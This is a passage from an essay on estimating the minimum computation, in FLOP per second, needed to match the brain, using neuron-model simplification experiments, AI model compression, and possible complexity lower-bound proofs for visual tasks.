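Simplified neuron models need to be tested in circuits that perform a task. An experimenter could put the small networks that imitate a cortical cell into a working model of a brain circuit, such as a mouse's visual system, then shrink them step by step and record when performance falls. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simplest spiking neuron models take 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, and those with realistic ion channels take from a few hundred to well over a thousand. If the simplest models worked throughout the circuit, the correction for dendrites would drop from +1 to 0 and the middle estimate would fall tenfold. If the task needed elaborate dendrites, the brain's own count could be ten or more times the value assumed here, though the minimum would not necessarily rise with it.

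Compressing capable AI models bears more directly on the excess, because it doesn't involve the brain. Suppose a model matched people on everything, including continuous vision, with 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If engineers then shrank it a hundredfold with no loss, the upper bound on the minimum would fall to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A failure to shrink it would be weaker evidence, since a better method could still turn up. But if several unrelated methods all stopped at about the same size, that might justify raising the low end of the range by a factor of ten or so. Such experiments should also give the small model a library to consult. If this restored its performance, the missing parameters had been serving as memory, and we would learn little from the compression limit about how many operations are needed.

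A proof could raise the floor for good, because no later program could get around it. Reading a million optic fibres ten times a second takes 10^7 operations. If someone proved that a visual task on n signals takes at least n^1.5 operations, the floor would rise to

(10^6)^1.5 × 10 = 10^10 FLOP/s,

and a proof of n^2 would raise it to 10^13, above the middle estimate. The 2026 result on matrix multiplication shows that strong new bounds are possible even where experts expected none. A bound on seeing would be harder to get. It would have to apply to scenes that people actually meet, since most hardness results concern the worst possible inputs. It would also have to allow as many mistakes as people make, and to hold for programs with as much stored knowledge as the memory limit permits.
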